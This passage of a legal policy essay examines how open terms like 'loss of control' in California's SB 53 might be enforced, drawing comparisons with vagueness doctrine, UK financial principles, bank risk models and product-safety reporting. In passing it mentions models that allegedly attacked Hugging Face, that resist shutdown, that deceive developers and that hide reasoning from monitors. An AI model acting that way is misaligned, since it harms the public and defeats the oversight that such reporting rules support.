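This is good evidence that open wording lets enforcement adapt. The attorney general sued within about four months of the attack, under laws whose drafters had never heard of AI agents. The case is much weaker evidence that leaving "loss of control" undefined in SB 53 was useful, because the state relied on other terms.

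Even a case filed quickly can take many years to resolve. Several California counties and cities sued companies under public nuisance law for promoting lead paint decades earlier. They filed the first complaint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. With a similar delay, a frontier-AI developer would not learn until 2045 whether a test in 2026 was lawful.

Even if the state wins, the case might not produce a usable definition. The state wants an order stopping OpenAI's allegedly dangerous practices, but a court order normally has to be specific enough for the company to follow. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" data-security programme, because the order did not identify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order telling OpenAI to keep its models under control could face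 the same objection. A requirement to cut off any test agent that reaches the public internet would be much less vulnerable to it. Other developers' lawyers would read such an order, but it would bind only OpenAI.

### Honest mistakes under SB 53

SB 53's exception for honest mistakes protects a developer from liability for a misleading statement only if the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

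The developer in the earlier example defines loss of control as a model running on computers the developer cannot reach, so it files no report when a disobedient model on the developer's own servers injures someone. It might later announce that it has never lost control of a model. If a court adopts a broader definition, the exception may excuse the announcement but not the missing report, because it applies only to statements.

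Publishing the definition in advance would help the developer show good faith. An email in which its own engineers called the definition absurd would be evidence against good faith. To decide whether the announcement was reasonable, a court would probably compare the definition with other developers' definitions and the Code's. The exception could therefore lead a judge to describe a reasonable definition, even if the developer wins.

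### How vague a law may be

A company can also challenge an undefined term by arguing that it makes the law unconstitutionally vague. US courts have long held that a law violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people must guess at its meaning or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal laws or restrictions on speech.

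The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers among other things, challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can be expected to read the laws that affect them and may be able to ask officials for clarification. It also held that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal ones. Because Flipside challenged the whole ordinance, it had to show that the wording was too vague in all its applications, and the ordinance clearly covered some of the shop's goods.

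A similar vagueness challenge to SB 53's loss-of-control clause would probably fail. If a model resists every attempt to shut it down and injures someone in the process, nearly everyone would call that a loss of control. The penalties are also civil and apply only to large developers, which can afford good lawyers. But those lawyers have no official definition to consult, and the Office of Emergency Services has little power to supply one. The Supreme Court also weakened the rule that a law must be vague in all its applications to be struck down. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal case, it held that one clear example does not save an otherwise hopelessly vague provision.

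A developer would have a better chance of a successful challenge if it waited for a doubtful case. If California tried to penalise it for not reporting an injury caused by a loose network cable, the developer could argue that the act did not make clear that an ordinary equipment failure had to be reported.

The stricter test for speech could affect other parts of SB 53. A developer that must publish its views on catastrophic risk may argue that the state is compelling it to speak. xAI has already asked a federal court to block another California statute, AB 2013, arguing that it is unconstitutional on its face. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj describes xAI's main grounds as forced disclosure of trade secrets and compelled speech, and thinks the same arguments could be used against other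 AI transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the challenge and published the summaries.

Vagueness was a more prominent argument in Minnesota, where the company that runs X sued in April 2025 over a ban on deceptive AI-generated media meant to influence elections. It claimed that platforms could not tell which posts the law prohibited. Because that statute restricts political speech and carries criminal penalties, courts test its wording more strictly than they would the wording of a duty to send the state a confidential incident report.

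### Changing the meaning after the event

Even a valid law may not support a penalty if the company had no fair warning of how officials would read it. General Electric won on this ground in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). The company had drained toxic chemicals from old electrical transformers, rinsed them with solvent, and distilled the used solvent so that it could reuse most of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that its regulations did not allow the distillation and fined the company $25,000. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading as permissible but cancelled the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". Different divisions of the agency had disagreed about it.

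The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in *FCC v. Fox* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television. In 2004 it announced that even a single one could be indecent, then found that two earlier live Fox broadcasts had broken the law. It also penalised ABC stations for about seven seconds of nudity shown in 2003. The Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had no notice of the stricter policy when the programmes went out. The commission remained free to revise the policy.

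These cases limit adaptive enforcement. An official can give an old term a new meaning, but may be unable to punish companies for what they did before anyone could have expected the change. If California announces in March 2027 that people have lost control of a model when they depend on it too heavily to switch it off, developers will have warning from then on, but a penalty for failing to report such a case in February would be much harder to defend.

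Careless official statements can make this worse. In August, Jonathan Snow said that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's threshold. If another model deceives its developer during a hacking test and the state seeks a penalty, the company will cite that statement. The state can answer that the attorney general, not Snow's office, enforces the act, but a judge may question whether a company could be expected to understand a duty better than the agency that receives the reports.

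But developers will probably get less protection than General Electric did. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel group whose computers had been hacked three times, with the payment details of more than 619,000 customers stolen, argued that nobody had told it which security measures the federal ban on "unfair" practices required. The appeals court answered that "ascertainable certainty" matters when an agency asks judges to defer to its interpretation. When judges interpret a civil statute themselves, the company is entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. California's courts would probably interpret SB 53 themselves, since no agency has clear authority to define its risk terms. Neither decision binds those courts, but the reasoning in *Wyndham* fits SB 53 better, and it also fits the state's present case against OpenAI.

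### Who has the last word

Under *Loper Bright*, federal judges interpreting a federal AI statute would have to find the best reading of ambiguous terms themselves instead of deferring to an agency, though they could still consider the agency's view.

The decision still allows Congress to give an agency express power to define a term. Judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned properly. For example, judges will decide what "loss of control" means if a statute uses the phrase without saying who defines it. Adding "as defined by the Secretary of Commerce" would give the secretary considerable freedom to define the phrase and to revise the definition as the technology changes.

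*Loper Bright* does not bind California's courts on state law, and they had their own approach well before 2024. In *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the state's Supreme Court held that judges interpret statutes independently and give an agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify. They give more weight to a careful and consistent view from an agency with technical expertise. The Office of Emergency Services has not yet had time to develop such a view on "loss of control".

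### Legal certainty in Europe

EU law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their consequences but leaves considerable room for open terms. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations argued that an EU law penalising pollution caused by "serious negligence" was too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed, noting that every member state's legal system already used the idea of negligence and explaining that serious negligence meant a patent breach of a duty of care.

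That reasoning would help the Commission defend words like "appropriate", which European courts have interpreted for decades. It would help less with "loss of control", because national courts lack long experience in judging whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The Commission would therefore have to rely more on the Code's definition and its own guidance.

Companies may also get less protection in the EU against a change of approach. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Commission had applied a new, harsher method of calculating fines to a price-fixing cartel that predated the method. The Court of Justice upheld this because the companies could reasonably have foreseen that fines might rise. The Court accepted that an unforeseeable new reading of an offence could not apply to past conduct, but it expected businesses to take particular care in judging their legal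 risks. Frontier developers would struggle to argue that stricter readings of the Code were unforeseeable, because the Code provides for interpretation by purpose.

### What a regulator needs in order to adapt

The adaptive enforcement claim assumes officials will notice when an old interpretation no longer works. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack, and California officials learned of it from public disclosures. If the models had attacked a target with weaker security, the state might have had nothing to investigate.

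Officials also need the technical knowledge to ask good follow-up questions. Alabama's requests were effective partly because they described things a model does, such as using credentials. Writing a request about models that hide their reasoning from monitors would require more expertise, and checking the answer would require still more. The AI Office can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. California's attorney general can also hire experts, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give the attorney general the right to test a model.

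The state also has to compel answers. OpenAI's alleged response to the California subpoena suggests that a legal power to demand documents may not be enough when only the company knows which documents exist. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, including sworn testimony, but it takes time and lawyers. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight government lawyers besides Bonta.

Undefined terms let regulators and courts adapt a law to a new case only if those terms are keeping the law from applying. In the Hugging Face case, the obstacle was SB 53's injury requirement, which a judge cannot remove through interpretation.

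Finally, officials must be willing to risk losing in court. Suppose a lawsuit over the meaning of "loss of control" would take the state 5 units of effort, and the state has a 60% chance of winning. A win would be worth 20 units, because every developer would have to follow the broader reading. A loss would do 10 units of harm, because every developer could then rely on the narrower one. The expected gain is 3 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 − 5). If the company offers a settlement worth 6 that takes only 1 unit of effort to negotiate, the state gains 5 and should accept. The company pays and improves its safeguards, but its competitors still don't know what the term means.

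## Lessons from financial regulation

Financial regulators have enforced open terms for decades, so their record shows how the three claims about undefined terms can hold up in practice. British regulators used a few broad principles to punish conduct nobody had foreseen, which fits the adaptive enforcement claim. Under an international agreement on bank safety, large banks began to estimate their own risk, much as AI developers now define their own risk tiers. Money-laundering law fits the minimal compliance claim poorly, because banks unsure of what counts as "suspicious" have sent governments millions of reports.

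### Eleven Principles

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated most of Britain's financial industry from 2001 to 2013. Its handbook was several thousand pages long, but eleven short Principles for Businesses set out every firm's basic obligations. Principle 2 required a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence, and Principle 6 required it to treat its customers fairly. These are standards in Kaplow's sense. Firms had to work out for themselves what the Principles meant, and the FSA could fine a firm that got it wrong, provided it could show the firm was at fault.

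In August 2004, five traders in Citigroup's London office used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market had to close. Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) explains that no rule prohibited the strategy because neither the rule-makers nor anyone else in the market had thought of it. The UK's Financial Services Authority relied only on its two Principles on diligence and risk management. Within a year it had fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

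Principle 11 is the closest to SB 53's reporting duty. It required a firm to tell the FSA "anything relating to the firm of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". In 2010 the FSA fined Goldman Sachs's London business £17.5 million, partly under this Principle, for failing to disclose an American fraud investigation involving one of its staff. The duty is far vaguer than "loss of control", but it applies even if nobody is injured. Under a similar duty in California, OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that it didn't have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

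### Northern Rock and the seven paradoxes

In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had run short of cash. The House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed the Financial Services Authority (FSA) for a "substantial failure of regulation". Black points out that the committee was criticising the FSA's risk-based supervision, its system for deciding which firms and risks needed most attention. The FSA failed to act because it had not watched the bank closely enough to see the need, not because its rules were broadly worded.

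The Principles lost favour anyway. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), Black agreed that the crisis had badly damaged the approach's reputation, but added that detailed rules had not done much better.

Black's earlier article helps to explain why people disagree about whether principles work. A regulator can have broadly worded rules without the supervision they need, which involves regular discussion of what the rules mean and close attention to results. Black calls the broad wording "formal" principles-based regulation and the style of supervision "substantive". She calls a regime with both "full", and it becomes "polycentric" when outsiders such as trade associations help to interpret the principles. SB 53's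 risk terms are broad enough to count as formal principles-based regulation, but California has little of the substantive supervision.

Even the full version, she argues, has seven paradoxes:

- **Interpretation.** General words can acquire precise but unwritten meanings. The London Stock Exchange's rules for its junior market did not say what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%.
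- **Communication.** Plain principles are easy for managers to understand, but the FSA explained its principles in so many speeches and papers that firms worried about missing something.
- **Compliance.** Firms are free to comply in their own way, yet many play safe or buy similar systems from the same consultants.
- **Enforcement.** Principles lack credibility unless the regulator punishes breaches, but if it punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules.
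- **Internal management.** The approach relies on firms' compliance departments, which it can overload unless they are already strong.
- **Ethics.** It is supposed to encourage an ethical culture, but it also makes firms treat compliance as a risk to manage.
- **Trust.** It can build trust between firms and their regulator, but it does not work unless they trust each other to begin with.

The paradox of trust causes California the most trouble. A developer that discusses a borderline incident frankly with officials must trust them not to use the conversation against it, but the Attorney General is now suing the developer with the best-known incident. Black also thought the approach needed restraint in litigation, which is hard to imagine in a state that enforces SB 53 only through lawsuits.

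### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance covers loan repayments if, for example, the borrower becomes too ill to work. British banks sold it widely and profitably, sometimes to people who could never have made a claim. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over regulating these sales in January 2005 and wrote detailed rules about what sellers had to disclose.

The FSA was also running an initiative called "treating customers fairly", which turned Principle 6 into six desired outcomes. One was that firms should design products for identified groups of customers and market them accordingly. The FSA's scrutiny was extensive, covering products from their design to the handling of complaints, but the bad sales continued. In the year to March 2009, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and customers, upheld 89% of the complaints it decided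 about this insurance.

In August 2010 the FSA told firms to judge past sales against the Principles as well as the detailed rules, and to compensate customers where a sale fell short. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court, arguing that the FSA had already decided what fairness required when it wrote the detailed rules, so it could not use the Principles to add to them afterwards.

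The FSA replied that this would leave absurd gaps. None of its specific insurance rules prohibited a firm from selling a policy to someone it knew could never claim. The rules also didn't prevent a firm that gave no advice from selling a policy that cost more, with interest, than it could pay out. The banks answered that the Principle on integrity would still cover a seller who knew the policy was useless.

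In *British Bankers Association v Financial Services Authority* (2011), Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the banks' case. He called the Principles the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA had added specific rules. A firm could therefore follow every specific rule and still owe compensation. However, the FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a specific rule. For example, it could require a salesman to explain a refund term aloud when the rules required only a written summary, but it could not punish him for providing the summary.

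The banks complained that new standards were being applied to old sales, and General Electric had won in America with a similar complaint. But the FSA had long warned in its handbook that the Principles applied to "new or unforeseen situations" and could require more than the specific rules did. Ouseley doubted that either the FSA or the ombudsman had changed its approach. SB 53 contains no such warning and, more importantly, no general duty to cover events outside its four kinds of critical safety incident, so the state has to look for another law when such an event occurs.

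The banks decided in May 2011 not to appeal, as New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported. By then, according to the FSA, customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gave £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion as the estimated cost to the industry of the FSA's measures. Firms had repaid £38.3 billion by the end of 2019, about twelve times the higher figure, although some of those repayments followed a later Supreme Court decision about hidden commissions.

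This case is the best evidence in finance for the adaptive enforcement claim, since an unchanged sentence about fairness led to one of the largest consumer repayments in British history. But the judgment came more than six years after the FSA took responsibility, and the Principles did much more to compensate customers than to protect them. That delay is tolerable when a bank can return the money with interest, but it would be much less so if an escaped AI model had killed people.

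### From fair treatment to good outcomes

Britain responded with a more demanding principle. In July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over this part of the FSA's work in 2013, introduced the Consumer Duty. Its central requirement, Principle 12, is that a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Where it applies, it replaces the older Principles on fair treatment and clear communication. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm, collect evidence of how their customers fare, and have their boards assess the results every year.

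"Good outcomes" is no more precise than "fairly", but the duty to collect evidence makes a bad interpretation easier to find. For example, a bank that sells useless insurance should now see very few successful claims in its own figures. The FCA also published more than 100 pages of guidance on the one short sentence that requires good outcomes, as Black's communication paradox would predict.

The FCA has been trimming the regime since. In 2025 it dropped its expectation that every board appoint a "champion" for the Duty. That September, after the government asked how the Duty affected wholesale firms, which mostly deal with other businesses, the FCA promised to clarify and narrow how it applies to them, with consultations running into 2026. Despite the Duty's open wording, the FCA has still had to revise the regime regularly, but most of the changes concern who must comply and how they show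 it, and the central sentence has stayed the same.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks fund their lending partly with their owners' money, or capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under Basel I, an international agreement, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own statistical models instead. A bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula set by regulators required less capital for lower estimates.

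This delegation was more careful than SB 53's. Regulators had defined what the banks were to estimate. A bank had to use each model internally for at least three years before it could get official approval, and had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how well it worked to base banks' capital requirements on their own risk models. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, only 45 large ones adopted this approach. They moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models, so for several years each bank's risk estimates determined its capital requirements for some loans but not for others.

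| Loans from the 45 banks | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that actually defaulted | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default that year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

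The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest among the safest borrowers, where the formula meant a low estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. For an unsecured loan of €100, that meant €1.90 of capital instead of €6.10. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

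The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not cut their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new approach, a change supervisors would have noticed. The error was concentrated in new loans, perhaps because staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a firm's managers or prospects. A more innocent explanation is that borrowers tend to end up with whichever bank is most optimistic about them, so estimates on new loans will be too low even if every bank is honest. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported.

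This result should worry anyone who relies on developers' own risk tiers. The German banks were estimating a well-defined quantity, and their estimates could be checked against thousands of defaults. A developer deciding whether its model can "reliably" evade monitoring must answer a vaguer question with almost no comparable record. Developers also have a similar incentive to understate risk, since a lower tier can mean fewer safeguards or an earlier release, and Karnofsky described such pressure at Anthropic. Good faith only partly addresses the problem, because the German estimates could have drifted without anyone deciding to falsify them.

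Delegation also favoured the biggest firms. Only large banks could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the standard approach.

### A floor under the banks' estimates

The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis. The committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries, still let banks use internal models but limited how much the models could reduce their capital requirements. Under the output floor announced in December 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk, which determine its capital requirement) may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The Bundesbank's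 *Basel III reform* describes this as capping the saving from models at 27.5%.

The output floor lets banks use their knowledge but makes optimistic risk estimates less profitable. It does nothing about optimistic estimates that stay above the floor, and governments have been slow to adopt it. Britain planned to introduce most of the Basel III package in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), almost twenty years after Germany first let banks use internal models. In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed that the largest banks stop using the approaches that rely on internal models, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. According to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, the regulators also abandoned the output floor, which departed from the international agreement and divided senior officials at the Federal Reserve.

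AI regulators could not copy either solution directly, because both depend on a standard method that gives a tolerable answer without the firm's help. Nobody has an equivalent method for loss of control. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will resist being shut down.

### When banks report too much

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves the proceeds of crime. The law leaves banks to decide what is suspicious, and examiners and prosecutors later judge those decisions. Banks filed about 81,000 of these suspicious activity reports in 1997. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million. Some of the growth came from extending the duty to other businesses, such as casinos and stockbrokers, but banks also file far more than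 they did.

The economist Előd Takáts explained how this can make reports less useful in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank can never be certain that a transaction is criminal. It faces a fine if it stays silent about one that turns out to be, but usually no penalty for reporting an innocent one. In a simplified version of his model, let p be the chance that a transaction is criminal, q the chance that the government discovers an unreported crime, F the fine and c the cost of a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

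p × q × F > c.

Suppose a report costs a bank $500 to file, and a crime it fails to report has a 5% chance of being discovered. If the fine is $100,000, the bank minimizes its expected costs by reporting any transaction with more than a 10% chance of being criminal. Raising the fine to $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

Suppose banks file 2,000 reports under a smaller fine, 500 of them about real crimes, and 100,000 under a larger fine, 900 of them about real crimes. If investigators can examine only 2,000 reports and cannot tell which concern real crimes, they find 500 crimes under the smaller fine and about 18 under the larger one. In the extreme case, a bank reports everything and has no reason to monitor its customers, since its reports no longer depend on what it finds. Takáts recommended lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

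The evidence that real reports have lost their value is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found in 2018 that a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But banks dislike the cost of reporting, and they may never hear about it when investigators search old reports for a suspect they already have. Software can also rank reports, so investigators don't have to choose blindly, as they do in the example.

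Large penalties have not made every bank cautious. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. The same open-ended duty can therefore lead some banks to file a very large number of reports while another neglects its monitoring.

American officials have tried to reduce defensive reporting by clarifying what they do not expect of banks. In October 2025 they told banks that a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports is not suspicious for that reason alone, and that banks need not document every decision not to file a suspicious activity report. Waiving documentation suits a system with millions of reports, but it would be a poor model for SB 53, because a developer's written record of why it did not report a serious malfunction might be the only evidence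 the state could later examine.

Excessive reporting is unlikely in California, where a developer may fear bad publicity from a report more than a penalty for not reporting. Banks worry less about publicity because their reports are confidential and the law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they name. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, but a developer with one famous incident would probably be identified anyway. Even if a few developers reported every doubtful event, California would receive far fewer reports in a year than American banks file in a day, unless developers forwarded automated alerts without checking them.

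### What financial supervisors had

Any comparison with AI has to allow for the tools that financial supervisors had, many of which AI regulators lack.

| Tool | Financial supervisors | California under SB 53 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to operate | Yes, and they can restrict or withdraw it | No | No licence, but the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market |
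| Staff inside firms | Resident examiners at the largest American banks; on-site reviews in Europe | No | No resident staff, but it can evaluate models |
| Data on losses | Quarterly records of German loans of €1.5 million or more, including defaults | Reports of critical safety incidents, if developers file them | Reports of serious incidents |
| Firms to compare | 1,603 German banks, 45 of them using their own models | A handful of developers | A handful, but with unredacted frameworks from those that sign the Code |
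| Complaints from those affected | An ombudsman with tens of thousands of insurance cases | A public portal, which officials need not review | Complaints from businesses that build on a model; alerts from a scientific panel |
| Power to make general rules | Yes | Almost none | Guidelines, which do not bind courts |

New York's new office will be able to make rules from 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but neither state will license developers or station its own staff at their companies.

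These differences weaken the hopeful lesson from payment protection insurance more than the gloomy one from bank capital. The FSA's Principles worked because the ombudsman could see a pattern in thousands of complaints and the FSA could order firms to review past sales. An AI regulator with the same wording but without such complaints or that power might never have learned that anything was wrong. German supervisors, by contrast, had most of the tools in the table, and the banks' estimates were still too low in every year from 2008 to 2012.

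Part of the reason is that supervisors checked banks' risk models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on individual loans, which would have revealed how risky the banks thought their borrowers were. The European Central Bank later sent about 100 staff on more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. AI regulators could look for similar evidence of what a developer believes. If a company tells the state that loss of control is unlikely but forbids its own staff to run the model unsupervised, that rule may be better evidence of the company's view than the rating it reported.

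AI regulators would also have an advantage over bank supervisors if they could test models themselves. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and an official with that access could give the model a thousand shutdown commands in a week to see how often it complies. A bank supervisor cannot lend to the same firm a thousand times to see how often it defaults.

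## Lessons from product-safety regulation

SB 53 requires AI developers to report on themselves, as American manufacturers have had to do since the 1970s, whereas banks mostly report suspicions about their customers. The terms that define what manufacturers must report are almost as open-ended as "loss of control", and manufacturers that report may have to recall every unit of the product they have sold.

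### Reporting a defect before it hurts anyone

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 applies to companies that make, import or sell consumer goods. A company must "immediately" inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if what it knows gives it reasonable grounds to conclude that one of its products has a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard". It must also report a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Both duties can arise before anyone is injured.

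The CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019), a regulation that dates from 1978, interprets these words. Its definition of a defect includes at least the dictionary meaning, a fault or flaw that causes weakness or failure. In the commission's examples, a kite made of electrically conductive material has a design defect if it can tangle in power lines while someone is holding the other end, even though the material also makes the kite more attractive. A power tool without adequate warnings is defective even if nobody has reported an injury. A knife's sharpness is not a defect, because a blunt knife would be useless.

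A garage fan that is supposed to clear carbon monoxide but doesn't is defective, even if nobody knows why it fails. AI developers often can't explain why a model didn't follow an instruction, and under the same approach they wouldn't need to explain the failure before reporting it.

The company must then ask whether the defect could create a substantial risk of injury. The commission considers the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold, the severity of the risk and any other relevant factor. Any one of these can be enough, so even a single defective product may count if it could seriously injure someone. The list gives no weights for these factors, which is the weakness Diver saw in such lists. The commission's staff currently address the remaining doubt by advising companies, "when in doubt, report", according to the CPSC website.

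"Immediately" was also vague until the CPSC (1974) set a 24-hour deadline. The table compares the commission's time limits with those in SB 53.

| Question | Consumer products under Part 1115 | Frontier models under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a reportable defect | Discovery of a critical safety incident |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of any employee able to see what the information means, who normally has up to 5 days to pass it on | Not stated |
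| How long may the company investigate? | 10 days, unless it can justify more | No stated limit |
| How soon must it report? | Within 24 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Must it concede that the case qualifies? | No, it can report and deny that there is a defect | It must explain why the incident qualifies |

A company normally has about 16 working days to report after an employee first sees a worrying complaint. It can't gain time by failing to investigate, because the commission treats it as knowing whatever a careful investigation would have found. Under a similar rule, the weeks of warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed before the Hugging Face attack came to light would have counted toward the deadline.

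The difference in the last row of the table may matter just as much. A developer that files a report in California has to explain why it thinks it lost control of a model, which its lawyers will be reluctant to put in writing, while a consumer-product manufacturer can submit the facts and argue about them later.

The commission has also tried more precise criteria. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) describes a voluntary "working model" under which companies that followed objective reporting criteria had a safe harbour from civil penalties.

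### When silence is cheaper than a recall

Since January 2022, a company that fails to report has faced a civil penalty of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, under the CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). Some settlements come close to the maximum. The *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Welch's office cites a $16.875 million settlement with Johnson Health Trading, which was slow to report a treadmill defect that injured more than 70 people.

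A recall can still cost more than the fine. If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and paying the maximum, its expected penalty is about $8.6 million, so it would expect to save money by hiding a defect that would cost $10 million to fix.

By September 2012, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, two executives at Gree USA, which sold Chinese-made dehumidifiers, had received several reports that the machines could catch fire. According to *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California), they did not tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission for at least six months and continued to sell the machines. Prosecutors said the two "did not want to pay the costs of a recall" (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Recall notices have linked more than 450 fires to a larger group of dehumidifiers from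 the same manufacturer.

The Gree companies agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and a criminal settlement of $91 million in 2021, according to *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). In 2023 a jury convicted two executives, Chu and Loh, of failing to report product hazards and of conspiring to defraud the government, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison. They were the first executives convicted of failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act, and both appealed, according to *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (Cooley, 2025).

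Criminal cases against companies are rare too. In August 2025, Royal Sovereign, which imported air conditioners that could catch fire, reached only the second corporate criminal settlement under the act (Morrison Foerster, *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution*, 2025).

The Gree convictions are weak evidence about vague terms, because the executives knew that they had to report. An AI executive who sincerely believed that a malfunction was not a loss of control would lack that knowledge. SB 53 also has no criminal penalties. The Gree case took almost 13 years from the first complaints to the sentences.

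### A matter of customer convenience

In early 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road. When this happened, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM asked an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

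Anton Valukas told the Senate that GM's engineers had known about the stalls since the cars first went into production but had not considered them a safety issue (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. They saw the switch as a problem of "customer convenience" (Valukas's report, quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

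Because of that label, committees debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, as they would for a rattling door. In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice about the stalls, asking them to suggest that customers take unneeded items off their key rings. GM did not send the notice to customers. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) reproduces part of the notice.

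In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. For years, investigators couldn't see why older cars had so many more accidents when the switch appeared unchanged. GM staff began to notice the airbag failures in 2007, and by 2011 they knew that the switch might be responsible. The explanation came only in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to order a recall.

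The engineers' label also had legal consequences. Under federal law, a carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once it has learned of a defect and decided in good faith that the defect relates to safety. It then has five working days to do so, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM. As long as GM called the stalls an inconvenience, it had no reason to think the five days had begun. SB 53's 15-day deadline has the same weakness. In 1983, in another case against GM, a federal judge ruled that the duty also arises when a carmaker should have recognised a safety defect. But that ruling could help only after someone outside the company found out about the defect.

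MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM had by then counted more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund had accepted 124 death claims by the time it finished in 2015.

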